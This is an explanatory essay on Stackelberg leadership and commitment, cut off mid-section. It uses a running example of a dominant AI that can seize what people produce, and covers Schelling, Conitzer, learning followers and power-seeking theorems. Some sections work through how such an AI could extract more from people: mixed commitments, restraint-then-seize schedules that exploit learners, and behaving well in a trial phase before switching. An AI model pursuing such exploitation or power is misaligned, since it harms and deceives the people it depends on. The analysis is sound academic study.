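# Stackelberg leadership: when commitment makes extra options safe, and whether a dominant AI would have it

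## Leaders, followers and how an extra option can hurt

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In this field, a Stackelberg leader is a player who commits to a course of action first. Another player, the follower, sees the commitment and then chooses a reply. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described the arrangement in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, a book about competition between firms.

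Having more options is an advantage for someone acting alone. Among several agents it can be a handicap, because people who learn that someone has a new option may change their own behaviour in anticipation of its use. This could matter for a dominant AI, meaning a system, or a group of systems acting as one, whose capabilities far exceed those of the humans it deals with. Such an AI would have many options that people would rather it lacked. Whether having them would hurt the AI depends a good deal on whether it could deal with people as a leader deals with followers.

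### The lone decision-maker

Suppose a commuter cycles to work rather than walking, and then a bus route opens. She takes the bus if it is better than cycling and otherwise keeps cycling, so the new option can't leave her worse off. More generally, let A be the set of her options and let f(a) be the value to her of option a. If A is replaced by a larger set B that contains it, the best option in A is also in B, so the maximum of f over B is at least as high as the maximum of f over A.

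The argument assumes that she can recognise the best option available to her, can consider the new one without any loss, and is free to reject it. It also assumes, less obviously, that adding an option doesn't change f. Cycling takes twenty minutes whether or not the bus exists, because the bus doesn't affect the hills or the headwinds. When other agents are involved, adding an option may change f.

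### Two players

In this example, an AI can restrain itself or seize what people make, and people can produce or withhold their effort. Each cell of the table gives the AI's payoff first and the people's second.

| | People produce | People withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **AI restrains itself** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **AI seizes** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the AI has only the top row, people get 2 for producing and 1 for withholding, so they produce and the AI gets 3.

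Suppose the AI now has the bottom row as well, and both sides choose at the same time. A player's best response is the action that gives that player the most, given what the other player does. Seizing is the AI's best response to both production (4 against 3) and withholding (2 against 1). People can work this out, so they expect seizure. Producing would then give them 0 and withholding would give them 1, so they withhold. The AI ends up with 2 instead of 3, and people end up with 1 instead of 2.

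This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which neither player can gain by changing its action alone. Both sides would do better if the AI chose restraint and the other player chose production, but that is not an equilibrium, because an AI that expected production would gain by switching to seizure.

The AI picks its best action at every point and still ends up worse off, because the new option lowered the value of the old one. Restraint brought 3 when people had nothing to fear, but it brings only 1 once they withhold, so the AI does better to seize and get 2. It can't fix this by privately resolving to ignore the option, as the commuter can ignore the bus, because people respond to what they expect the AI to do, and they have good reason to expect seizure.

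The loss also depends on people knowing about the option. If the AI's power to seize were secret, people would go on producing and the AI would collect 4. So the option raises the AI's payoff by one unit when it is hidden and lowers it by one unit when it is known.

Whether the extra option hurts the AI also depends on how much the AI gains by using it. If its payoff from seizing productive people falls from 4 to 2.5, there is again an equilibrium in which the AI shows restraint and people produce. The equilibrium in which the AI seizes and people withhold also remains, so the extra option could still hurt the AI but is no longer certain to.

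*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a game of almost the same shape, now a standard illustration of what commitment can do. The first player, like the AI, has an action that is better for her whatever the second player does. When the two choose at the same time, each gets 1. If she instead commits to her other action and the second player sees this before choosing, he does better by cooperating, and she gets 2. Adding 1 to all of the first player's payoffs, and 1 to the second player's payoffs wherever the first player takes her other action, gives the numbers in the table above. Neither addition changes which action either player prefers.

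A commitment, in this sense, is a choice the leader cannot later revise, even when revising would benefit her. Conitzer requires this, and also that the follower see what she has committed to before he moves. Stating a plan is not enough. If the first player only said that she would take the less tempting action, she would still gain by going back on her word, and the second player would anticipate this and act as if she had said nothing.

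### Stackelberg's two firms

Stackelberg himself studied duopolies, which are markets with two sellers. In the simplest version, both firms sell the same good and production costs nothing. One firm produces a quantity q1, the other produces q2, and the price is 1 − q1 − q2, so an increase in either firm's output lowers the price for both.

Consider the firm choosing q2. Its profit is price times quantity, (1 − q1 − q2)q2. The profit peaks where one more unit adds nothing, at 1 − q1 − 2q2 = 0, which gives a best response of

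q2 = (1 − q1)/2.

The more one firm sells, the less the other wants to sell. If the two firms choose at the same time (economists call this Cournot competition), each firm's quantity must be the best response to the other's. The only quantities that satisfy this are q1 = q2 = 1/3. The price is then 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9.

If one firm instead commits to q1 first, and its rival sees this, the rival will answer with (1 − q1)/2. The leader knows this, so it can write its own profit as q1(1 − q1)/2, which is largest at q1 = 1/2. The follower then sells 1/4, the price falls to 1/4, and the leader earns 1/8 while the follower earns 1/16. Montagnana, in *Oligopoly Notes*, derives these results step by step for any straight-line demand curve. The leader gains by producing more because its rival then finds it best to cut output from 1/3 to 1/4.

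Much of this depends on the leader's commitment to its output. Once the follower has settled on 1/4, the leader would like to cut its own output to 3/8, which would raise its profit from 8/64 to 9/64. If the follower suspected that the leader could still do so, it would have no reason to keep its output as low as 1/4, so the leader benefits from being unable to make the cut.

Being the leader is also worthwhile only if the other firm doesn't lead too. If both firms commit to 1/2, the price drops to zero and neither earns anything. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1996) call this outcome a Stackelberg war. They report that Stackelberg thought theory could not in general determine which of two firms would become the leader.

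Commitment also comes in degrees. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024), a leader first publicly restricts herself to one of a fixed list of subsets of her actions, then chooses from that subset at the same time as the follower chooses. The game is Stackelberg's if every subset holds a single action, and Cournot's if the only subset contains all her actions. When the subsets divide her range of actions into unbroken intervals, her payoffs lie between those of the two games. When the subsets have gaps, she can end up with less than her lowest Cournot payoff. Limited commitment can therefore be worse for her than none, at least if she has no way to decline to use it.

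### Binding oneself

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, extended the idea from markets to bargaining and military conflict. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) argues that losing freedom can make a party stronger in bargaining. Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory. He quoted his own formulation of it, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who was counting on that retreat must reconsider.

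The book also has less dramatic examples. If a statute binds a government's negotiators and the legislature has no prospect of meeting in time to amend it, they can hold a position that freer negotiators would end up conceding, because the other side can see that pressing for more is useless.

In Schelling's cases, an agent does better because others see it give up an option, whereas in the running AI example, an agent does worse because others see it gain one. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of game theory's main architects, crediting Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

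If committing benefits whoever does it alone, everyone will be tempted to try. According to van Damme and Hurkens, Schelling also saw that a player might hold back for fear that the opponent was about to commit too.

### A market that costs more than it earns

Bridges and statutes are things an agent gives up on purpose. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper published in a journal in 1985, works through an economic case in which an opportunity that simply comes an agent's way makes it poorer. The paper's general point is that what a firm does in one market can change its costs in another, and so change how its competitors behave there.

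Harks and von Falkenhausen (2016) retell the example with its numbers in *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*. Two firms compete in a market where the price is 200 minus the total they sell. One of them also has a side market to itself, where it can sell any amount at a fixed price of 50. Making q units costs q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. In equilibrium, both firms sell 50 units in the shared market and earn 3,750 each. The firm with the side market doesn't use it, because a fifty-first unit would cost about as much to make as it would sell for there.

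Then the side price rises to 55, which makes it worthwhile for the firm to sell 8 units there. This raises the cost of making each further unit, so the firm cuts its sales in the shared market to 47. Its rival responds by expanding to 51. The firm ends up earning 3,721.5, less than before the price rose, and its rival earns 3,901.5.

The loss comes entirely from the rival's reaction. If the rival had stayed at 50 units, the firm would have split its output slightly differently and earned 3,768.75, a gain of 18.75. The new opportunity helps in that case, as it must for a lone decision-maker. Once the rival responds, the gain becomes a loss of 28.5. The firm cannot avoid this by resolving to stay out of the side market, for the same reason that the AI could not rule out seizure by resolving against it. If the rival believed the resolution and held its output at 50, the firm would earn more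 by breaking it.

An extra option can hurt or help an agent, depending on how others react to it. In this market a firm sells more when its competitor sells less, and Bulow and his co-authors call such products strategic substitutes. If the products were strategic complements, the firm's cutback would lead its competitor to cut back too, and the firm would gain from that on top of what it earned in the side market.

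These figures come from a model, not a real firm, and the loss is small, at 0.76 per cent of profit. Harks and von Falkenhausen prove limits on how large such a loss can be when price follows a straight line and each extra unit costs at least as much to make as the one before. A firm can then lose at most 6.25 per cent of its profit when there are two firms, and at most 25 per cent with any number of firms. These limits depend on the straight-line prices. When price instead follows a particular kind of curve, they construct a case in which the better opportunity wipes out the firm's entire profit.

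The paper also describes the reverse case, in which a government taxes a firm's protected home market and so makes it less attractive. The firm would then compete harder abroad, which could raise its total profit by as much as a third. The tax commits the firm to competing abroad in roughly the way that burning the bridge commits the army to fighting.

Some agents are not open to this kind of harm. The AI and the firm both suffer because others act on a guess about what they will do, and a new option changes that guess. When a leader has visibly committed, others don't have to guess. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that, in a broad class of games, a player does at least as well by leading as by moving simultaneously. An ideal leader is also safe from extra options, but that is a separate claim and needs its own proof. Which agents are exempt,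 and would a dominant AI be one of them?

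## Why an ideal leader is never hurt by an extra option

The new bus couldn't hurt the commuter because it didn't change how long cycling took. Similarly, a new option can't hurt an ideal leader because it adds to the commitments she can make without changing how the follower would reply to any of the old ones.

### The proof

The leader's menu, X, is the whole set of commitments open to her. The follower has a response rule, R, which is a function from her commitments to his actions: if she commits to x, he does R(x). Let u(x, y) be her payoff when she commits to x and he does y. If she knows R, she can work out what each commitment is worth to her before she makes it:

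U(x) = u(x, R(x)).

The follower's choice is no longer a separate unknown, so the leader faces the same kind of problem as the commuter. She picks the commitment x* in X with the highest U, and U(x*) is her Stackelberg payoff.

Now let the menu grow from X to a larger set Y that contains X. The leader can still commit to x*, and if she does, the follower still does R(x*) and she still gets U(x*). So the best she can get from Y is at least U(x*).

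Almost all the weight rests on the word "still". The follower reacts to what the leader has committed to, and R(x*) stays the same whatever else she could have chosen. In the simultaneous version of the running example, by contrast, people had to infer the AI's choice from its menu. (Some followers may also care about the options a leader passed over, and for them the assumption fails.)

R doesn't have to be a best response. The follower may act from habit or spite, or misjudge his own interests, and the proof still works as long as the leader knows what he will do. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to build a method for training AI leaders. In one example, the leader is an online shopping platform that decides which sellers to display, and the followers are the sellers' pricing algorithms, which learn by trial and error and may never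 reach an equilibrium. The paper allows any fixed procedure that turns the leader's policy into a reply. If the procedure is random, U(x) is an average. The paper proves that the leader can find her best commitment by solving a problem with only one decision-maker, where the followers' learning is part of her environment.

The leader-follower setup has long been used to turn a game into a one-player problem. In a game, a player's payoff also depends on the other player's choice, so "choose whatever has the highest payoff" isn't yet a usable instruction. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in their founding treatise on game theory by imagining a second version of the game, in which one player chooses first and the other replies knowing that choice, so that it is clear what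 playing well means.

### The AI that can commit

Suppose the AI in the running example can make a binding commitment that people see. If it commits to seizure, people withhold and it gets 2. If it commits to restraint, they produce and it gets 3. It therefore commits to restraint, and gets the same payoff as before it could seize anything.

The AI can do better with a mixed commitment, which binds it to choose among actions with stated probabilities. Suppose it commits to restraint with probability p and seizure with probability 1 − p. People who produce get 2 if the AI shows restraint and 0 if it seizes, for an average of 2p. People who withhold get 1 either way, so people will produce as long as p is at least 1/2.

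If people produce, the AI gets 3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − p, so it does best with the lowest p that keeps them producing. That is p = 1/2, which gives the AI 3.5. If p is any lower, people withhold, and the AI gets at most 2.

| | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can only show restraint | 3 | 2 |
| AI can also seize, no commitment | 2 | 1 |
| AI can also seize, commits to one action | 3 | 2 |
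| AI can also seize, commits to probabilities | 3.5 | 1 |

The option that lowered the AI's payoff by 1 when it couldn't commit now raises it by 0.5, but people are no better off than they were without commitment. The proof applies only to the leader's payoff, and here the leader's gain comes out of the follower's payoff, which falls by even more.

Here too, the AI only gains possible commitments. Before it could seize, it could commit only to p = 1. Afterwards it can commit to any p from 0 to 1, and people respond to p = 1 as they did before.

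The example also shows why the leader has to know R. Suppose the AI chooses p = 0.4, wrongly expecting people to go on producing. Producing would give them only 0.8, so they stop, and the AI ends up with 1.6, which is less than it would have had without the option.

People must know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw when they choose. If the AI tossed a coin and then publicly committed to the result, people would produce after one result and withhold after the other, and the AI would average 2.5. Conitzer makes the general point that randomising over which action to commit to never beats committing to the best one.

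Passengers on a train line may know roughly how often inspectors check tickets without knowing whether an inspector is on today's train. In that case, the train operator can commit to a mixed strategy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, describe the general condition, which is that followers see the leader's long-run frequencies before they act, but not what she is doing this time. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*, list the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles airport police among the agencies that have adopted models of this kind.

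### When the follower is indifferent

At p = 1/2, producing and withholding are worth the same to people. The figure of 3.5 depends on them choosing to produce, because the AI would get only 1.5 if they withheld.

Game theorists call the outcome a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower settles ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one if he settles them against her. The choice of rule makes little difference to the AI's payoff in this game. The AI can commit to restraint with probability 0.51, which makes producing strictly better for people, and get 3.49. With probability 0.501 it gets 3.499. If ties go against it, the AI can get as close to 3.5 as it likes but can't reach it, so there is no best commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld adopt the favourable rule to ensure that one exists. The monotonicity proof doesn't need a best commitment, because whatever the leader could get from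 a commitment in the old menu, she can get from the same commitment in the new one, so the upper limit on her payoff can't fall.

Sometimes no such nudge is available. Suppose people could produce in two ways that are always equally good for them, but one is worth less to the AI. Changing p won't make them prefer the other. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in cases like this the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs fill an interval, whereas in most games there is a single value. The bottom of the interval is the payoff she can guarantee herself against a follower who acts in his own interests.

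Ties also leave a small gap in the claim that an ordinary follower won't react to the menu. If he knows the payoffs and maximises his own, his best responses to a given commitment don't depend on what else the leader could have chosen. But if two responses are equally good for him, he could choose the one she likes when her menu is short and the other when it is long, so she could lose from a new option. This can't happen if he breaks ties the same way before and after the menu grows.

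### Leading compared with moving at the same time

The comparison so far has been between a leader with fewer options and a leader with more. Whether leading is better than not leading is a separate question, and the answer depends on what kind of commitments the leader can make.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. When they choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to show each side half the time, which gives each an average payoff of 0. This is their simultaneous-move payoff, meaning what they get in Nash equilibrium when neither can commit first. If the player who wants a match has to commit to heads or to tails, and the other sees her choice, she loses every time and her payoff is −1.

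This doesn't contradict the proof. A leader who could commit only to heads would get −1, and adding tails to her menu leaves her at −1. Letting her commit to probabilities as well enlarges the menu again, and she then gets 0 by choosing heads and tails with equal probability.

If the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, leading is never worse for her than moving simultaneously. Suppose she commits to the probabilities she uses in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Every action the follower might play in that equilibrium is a best response to those probabilities. Her equilibrium payoff is an average of what she gets from those actions, so at least one of them gives her that much or more. If he breaks ties in her favour, or if she can induce him to choose that action, she gets at least her equilibrium payoff. The main theorem of von Stengel and Zamir also covers cases where neither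 condition holds. It shows that her lowest and highest payoffs as leader are at least as high as her lowest and highest Nash payoffs, respectively.

Their theorem extends to correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator randomly draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither player can gain by disobeying. A player can sometimes do better in a correlated equilibrium than in any Nash equilibrium, so this result is stronger. Conitzer and Korzhyk give an easy proof in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*. They let the leader act as mediator and commit to playing her own part of whatever she draws. The follower must still be willing to obey, but the leader's commitment removes the need for that constraint on her. She is therefore looking for her best correlated equilibrium with some of the constraints removed, and removing constraints can't lower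 a maximum. With one follower, she can do just as well by always sending him the same instruction, which amounts to an ordinary mixed commitment.

The running example also illustrates a result in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*. In games with finitely many actions and no awkward ties, if the leader's best commitment is to a single action, that action and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. If they didn't, some other action would give the leader a higher payoff against the same reply. She could then do better by committing to play that action a small fraction of the time, too rarely to change the follower's reply, so her original commitment wouldn't have been the best one.

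In the running example, seizure is the action that would pay more. The AI's temptation to seize from people who produce is what ruined its position when it couldn't commit, and it is also what makes the mixed commitment worth more than restraint alone. (Stackelberg's two firms are a different case. They choose from a continuous range of quantities, and a leader who commits to a single quantity already earns more than in Cournot competition.)

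### Finding the best commitment

One way to look for the best mixed commitment is to list mixtures and try each one. With ten actions and probabilities in whole percentages, there are more than four trillion mixtures, and the best one may use fractions of a percent that the list leaves out.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006. It works backwards from the follower's reply. For each action b that he might take, it finds the leader's best commitment among those to which b is a best response. If p(a) is the probability she puts on action a, and u1 and u2 are her payoff and his, the problem for b is to maximise

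Σ u1(a, b) p(a)

subject to

Σ [u2(a, b) − u2(a, b′)] p(a) ≥ 0 for every other follower action b′,

with the probabilities adding up to 1 and none of them negative. This is a linear program, meaning that the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers solve such problems quickly. The leader solves one program for each follower action and takes the best answer.

In the running example, the AI solves two programs. For "produce", it maximises 4 − p subject to 2p ≥ 1 and gets 3.5. For "withhold", it maximises 2 − p subject to 2p ≤ 1 and gets 2, which is lower.

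For two players, finding the best commitment is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as games grow. But the number of actions can be enormous, for example when each action is a set of roads to patrol. Blum and colleagues give a family of such games in which even getting close to the leader's best payoff is computationally hard, although each player can easily compute a best response to the other.

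A leader in a game like that may never find her best commitment. Extra options still won't hurt her as long as she only switches from her old commitment to one she knows is better.

### How much there is to gain

In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, being able to make a mixed commitment gives a player no advantage, because von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player can already secure the same average payoff without it. Conitzer also reports a result for games in which a defender guards targets and an attacker picks one. If any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy in the simultaneous game. She can then use the same strategy whether or not the attacker is watching.

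At the other extreme, commitment can multiply a leader's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. Consider a version of the running example in which, when people withhold, the AI gets 0 for restraint and 0.01 for seizure. Seizure is still its best action whatever people do, so without commitment it gets 0.01. With a mixed commitment it still gets 3.5, which is 350 times as much.

The traveller's dilemma is a less contrived case. In its usual form, two travellers have lost identical suitcases and each claims a sum between 2 and 100. The airline pays both the lower claim, plus 2 for whoever made it and minus 2 for the other. Each traveller wants to undercut the other by one, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. If one visibly commits to claiming 100, the other's best reply is 99, and the first gets 97. The leader earns slightly more by committing to a random mix of claims, and *On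 the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* reports that the leader and the follower then earn the same. It also finds that this solution, unlike the equilibrium, is close to what people do in experiments.

### Options for the follower, and several followers

The proof covers only options added for the leader, and she can still be hurt when the follower gains one. Suppose people gain a third option, leaving, which always gives them 1.5 and the AI nothing. To keep them producing, the AI must now make 2p at least 1.5, so it raises p to 3/4 and its payoff falls from 3.5 to 3.25. People's payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, even though nobody leaves.

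An extra option can also hurt the follower who gains it. Suppose the AI can commit only to a single action, and it commits to restraint, which gives people 2. Then people gain the option of working under guard. This gives the AI 3.5 and people 1.5 if the AI seizes, and gives both nothing if it shows restraint. People would now respond to seizure by working under guard, so the AI commits to seizure and people get 1.5 instead of 2.

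With several followers, R is harder to determine, because the leader's commitment leaves the followers in a game among themselves that may have more than one equilibrium. For example, two groups of people might each find it worthwhile to produce only if the other does. The same commitment could then lead both groups to produce or both to withhold. If they settle on producing when the AI's menu is short and on withholding when it is long, the AI loses from the longer menu even though nobody's payoffs have changed.

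The proof needs a fixed rule for which equilibrium the followers play after each commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that followers play the equilibrium that is best for the leader. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, study both this rule and the opposite one, where followers play the equilibrium that is worst for the leader. The proof works with either rule, provided the same rule applies before and after the leader gains an option. But von Stengel and Zamir find that the advantage of leading over moving simultaneously no longer holds in general with three or more players. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite a proof that, if followers play the equilibrium worst for the leader, finding the best commitment is intractable in large games even with only two followers, at least when the followers don't randomise.

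### An option that cannot hurt may still not be worth having

An extra option never hurts an ideal leader, but it may not help her either. If the AI can commit only to single actions, it gains nothing from the power to seize, so anything it gives up to acquire that power is wasted. If it can make mixed commitments, it would give up as much as 0.5 in payoff to acquire the power.

The value of an option also depends on which other options the leader has. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study leaders who can promise to pay the follower if he acts in a certain way. In one of their games, the leader gets nothing in equilibrium. Neither mixed commitments nor promises of payment alone can raise her payoff above zero, but with both she gets 1/3. In the running example, by contrast, payments add nothing, because raising people's average payoff by 0.2 through extra restraint lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1,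 while paying them the 0.2 would lower it by 0.2.

Acquiring an option may itself provoke a response. People who see the AI building the means to seize might stop producing while it builds, before it has committed to anything. The proof applies only if the AI commits early enough for the commitment to cover the building too.

"Option" can also mean either an action the leader could commit to or an action still open to her after she has committed. The proof is about the first kind. A leader wants as many actions as possible to choose from before she commits, and she gives up her freedom to depart from her choice afterwards. Once people have produced under the half-and-half commitment, the AI would rather seize for certain, which would give it 4. If it were free to do that, it would be back to getting 2.

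Gerstgrasser and colleagues had to guard against the same problem when training their leaders. Their followers learn by interacting with the leader before the real game begins. A leader who could tell this trial period from the real game could behave well until the followers had adapted, and then switch. Her high score would not measure what commitment can achieve, because the followers would have been responding to a policy she never meant to use in the real game. They therefore required the leader to act the same way in both phases whenever she faces the same situation.

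In the simulations, the programmers impose that requirement on the leader. Outside them, a leader has to find a way to bind herself, and Bizzotto and colleagues showed that binding herself only partly is not always safe.

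## The view that a dominant AI would come close to the ideal leader

The case that a dominant AI would deal with people as an ideal leader deals with a follower has to be pieced together from several writers, most of whom were working on other questions. An ideal leader must bind herself, show the follower that she has done so, and know how the follower will respond. There is some reason to expect a very capable AI to do each of these better than a person or a government.

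### Binding, predicting and overpowering

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that an AI could make commitments that humans can't. This is part of his reply to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, so we shouldn't expect many from advanced AI either. His example is grim trigger, a strategy in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats once, then punishes it forever. A person who vows to do this will probably relent at some point, whereas an AI could "just alter the code" to commit itself. Kokotajlo adds that an AI would find it easier to make its commitments credible, that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and that they might have less reason to protect their reputations.

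The point about code is plausible as far as it goes, though an AI that can rewrite itself once can presumably do it again, unless it also gives up that ability. On credibility, the essay asserts more than it explains. It leans on cases where agents can follow each other's reasoning closely enough to make bluffing impossible, and people are not in that position with an AI. (Kokotajlo's main worry is that AIs will rush to commit before they have thought enough.)

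A leader also has to know the follower's response rule. An AI that thinks much faster than people, and has seen far more of their behaviour than any person has, should learn this rule more easily than a person would. How well any AI could learn it is an empirical question, but a rough estimate may be enough. If the AI in the running example thinks people will produce when the probability of restraint is at least 1/2, but suspects the true threshold could be as high as 0.6, it can commit to restraint with probability 0.6 and get 3.4 rather than 3.5.

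The third part of the case concerns power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power in terms of the lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. This is close to the commuter's argument about the bus, with the added point that the larger set serves some goals strictly better.

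Most real choices involve trade-offs, which can make it impossible to say which of two positions has more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and faces equal chances of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome instead of avoiding it 11 times in 12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Neither position simply has more power, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

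Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no agent can do better, whatever its goals. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects without it are already very good or getting it would require a very large sacrifice. If even the strongest agent can't expect to come close to absolute power, we can predict much less about what an AI will do from the fact that power is useful.

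This makes a powerful AI easier for us to predict, which is different from making people easier for the AI to predict. An example from Tarsney connects the two. Some friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. In this framework, an agent's power depends on how others are disposed to respond, so their response rule is already part of that power.

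If the AI in the running example had absolute power, it could seize and still make people produce, which would get it 4. It would not need commitments. Extra options would be harmless to it, as they are to the commuter, because nobody's reaction could get in its way. Leadership matters to an AI that is strong but still needs people to choose to produce.

### Followers who learn from experience

So far, we have assumed that the follower sees a commitment and responds to it. But people often judge an institution or a machine by how it has treated them, without seeing a binding promise. A leader can also do well against such followers, sometimes earning more than her Stackelberg payoff.

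Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a repeated two-player game in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. One player, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that over a long enough run his average payoff is about as good as if he had always played the single action that was best in hindsight. The other player knows this and can average as close as she likes to her Stackelberg payoff by playing her best mixed commitment in every round, with the usual slight adjustment to avoid ties. Any reply other than the one she wants then gives him a lower expected payoff, so he can make such replies in only a vanishing share of the rounds.

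In the running example, the AI could show restraint at random in 51 per cent of rounds. People would learn to produce in nearly every round, and the AI would get an average payoff of about 3.49 without proving anything to anyone.

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes the Stackelberg payoff as the most a leader can average by fixing one action throughout, so she has to change her behaviour over time to do better. Suppose that in each round people choose whatever would have earned them the most over all the rounds so far. The AI shows restraint for 50 rounds and then seizes for 50. After the first 50, producing would have earned people 100 in total and withholding 50. From then on, producing earns them nothing and withholding earns 1 a round, so withholding catches up only at the end. People therefore produce throughout, and the AI averages 3.5, the same as with the half-and-half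 commitment, without tossing a coin or promising anything.

Now give people a third action, stockpiling, in which they produce goods but keep them in a store.

| | People produce | People withhold | People stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI restrains itself** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.75 |
| **AI seizes** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 | 4, 0.5 |

If people see and believe a commitment, they now produce only when the probability of restraint is at least 2/3, because stockpiling is safer below that. The AI's Stackelberg payoff is therefore 4 − 2/3, or about 3.33. (Getting people to stockpile would bring it 2.8 at most.)

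If people choose the action that would have earned them the most in total over past rounds, the AI can do better by showing restraint for 40 rounds and then seizing for 60. The table shows what each action would have earned people by then.

| After round | Produce | Withhold | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

People produce until about round 60 and then stockpile until the end. The AI gets 3 in each of the first 40 rounds and 4 in each of the remaining 60, an average of 3.6. Stockpiling is a sensible response to the mix of restraint and seizure in people's records, but by the time they start, the AI is only seizing, and they would do better to withhold.

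Deng and colleagues prove that such games exist for any learner who nearly always plays the action with the best record so far, as several standard learning algorithms do. They also show that the leader can't beat her Stackelberg payoff by more than a negligible amount when the learner has only two actions, or when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Before people could stockpile, they had only two actions, which is why the AI got no more than 3.5.

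She can't do it either if the learner meets a stricter standard, having no "swap regret". This means that for each action he used, no other action would have done better in the rounds when he used it. In the example, people earned 100 altogether, as much as any single action would have earned them, so they have no regret by the ordinary standard. But they earned only 20 in the 40 rounds when they stockpiled, and withholding would have earned them 40 in those rounds. Learners who check each action separately will stop falling for the trick.

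*Optimism as a Vulnerability*, a preprint by Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), describes a similar trap for a follower that uses "upper confidence bound", a common rule for choosing among options of unknown value. The follower takes each option's average reward so far, adds a bonus that is larger for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest total. The leader makes one option very rewarding for a while, then starts exploiting the follower when it chooses that option. The follower keeps returning to it because its average reward takes time to fall. The preprint proves that the leader can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff this way if the exploitation lasts long enough to make up for what the leader gave up while setting the bait, and if the leader knows all the payoffs and can see the follower's running averages.

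The preprint's simulations are less encouraging for the leader. In generated games with ten actions a side, she did worse on average than if she had kept to her Stackelberg commitment, and in games about guarding targets she did only slightly better. In a game built to meet the proof's assumptions, she gained about 55,000 units over 200,000 rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1 per round. But she gained this only by returning to the Stackelberg commitment once the follower had escaped, and when she kept exploiting she ended up behind. A follower that tested for sudden changes in its rewards escaped after three rounds and left her slightly worse off.

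A dominant AI would also face many learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a simple game in which a leader facing two no-regret learners gets strictly less than her Stackelberg payoff. Even with a single learner, the best schedule may be hard to find. Deng and colleagues reduce the search to a control problem, in which the leader steers the learner's running totals, but leave open how to solve it efficiently. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) studies the same question.

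These results are consistent with the claim that the Stackelberg payoff is the most a leader can get by committing. If we treat the whole 100-round schedule as one commitment and the learning rule as the response rule, then 3.6 is a payoff the leader can get by committing in this longer game. The proof about extra options therefore applies to schedules too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had to forbid the leader from switching once the followers had adapted.

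These results give limited support to the view that a dominant AI would resemble an ideal leader. They suggest that an AI could do without visible commitments when people judge it only by its record. But people also ask why an AI is behaving well, and someone who suspects a switch in round 41 will react before the totals change.

### The power-seeking theorems

If a dominant AI were a leader, extra options could never make it worse off. But being a leader would not by itself satisfy the assumptions of the well-known theorems meant to show that AI agents with most goals have reason to seek power.

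*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. Each state carries a reward, and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. The transition function stays the same whatever policy the agent adopts.

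Let V*(s) be the value to the agent of starting in state s and following the best policy for its reward function R. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average of this over many possible reward functions, after two corrections:

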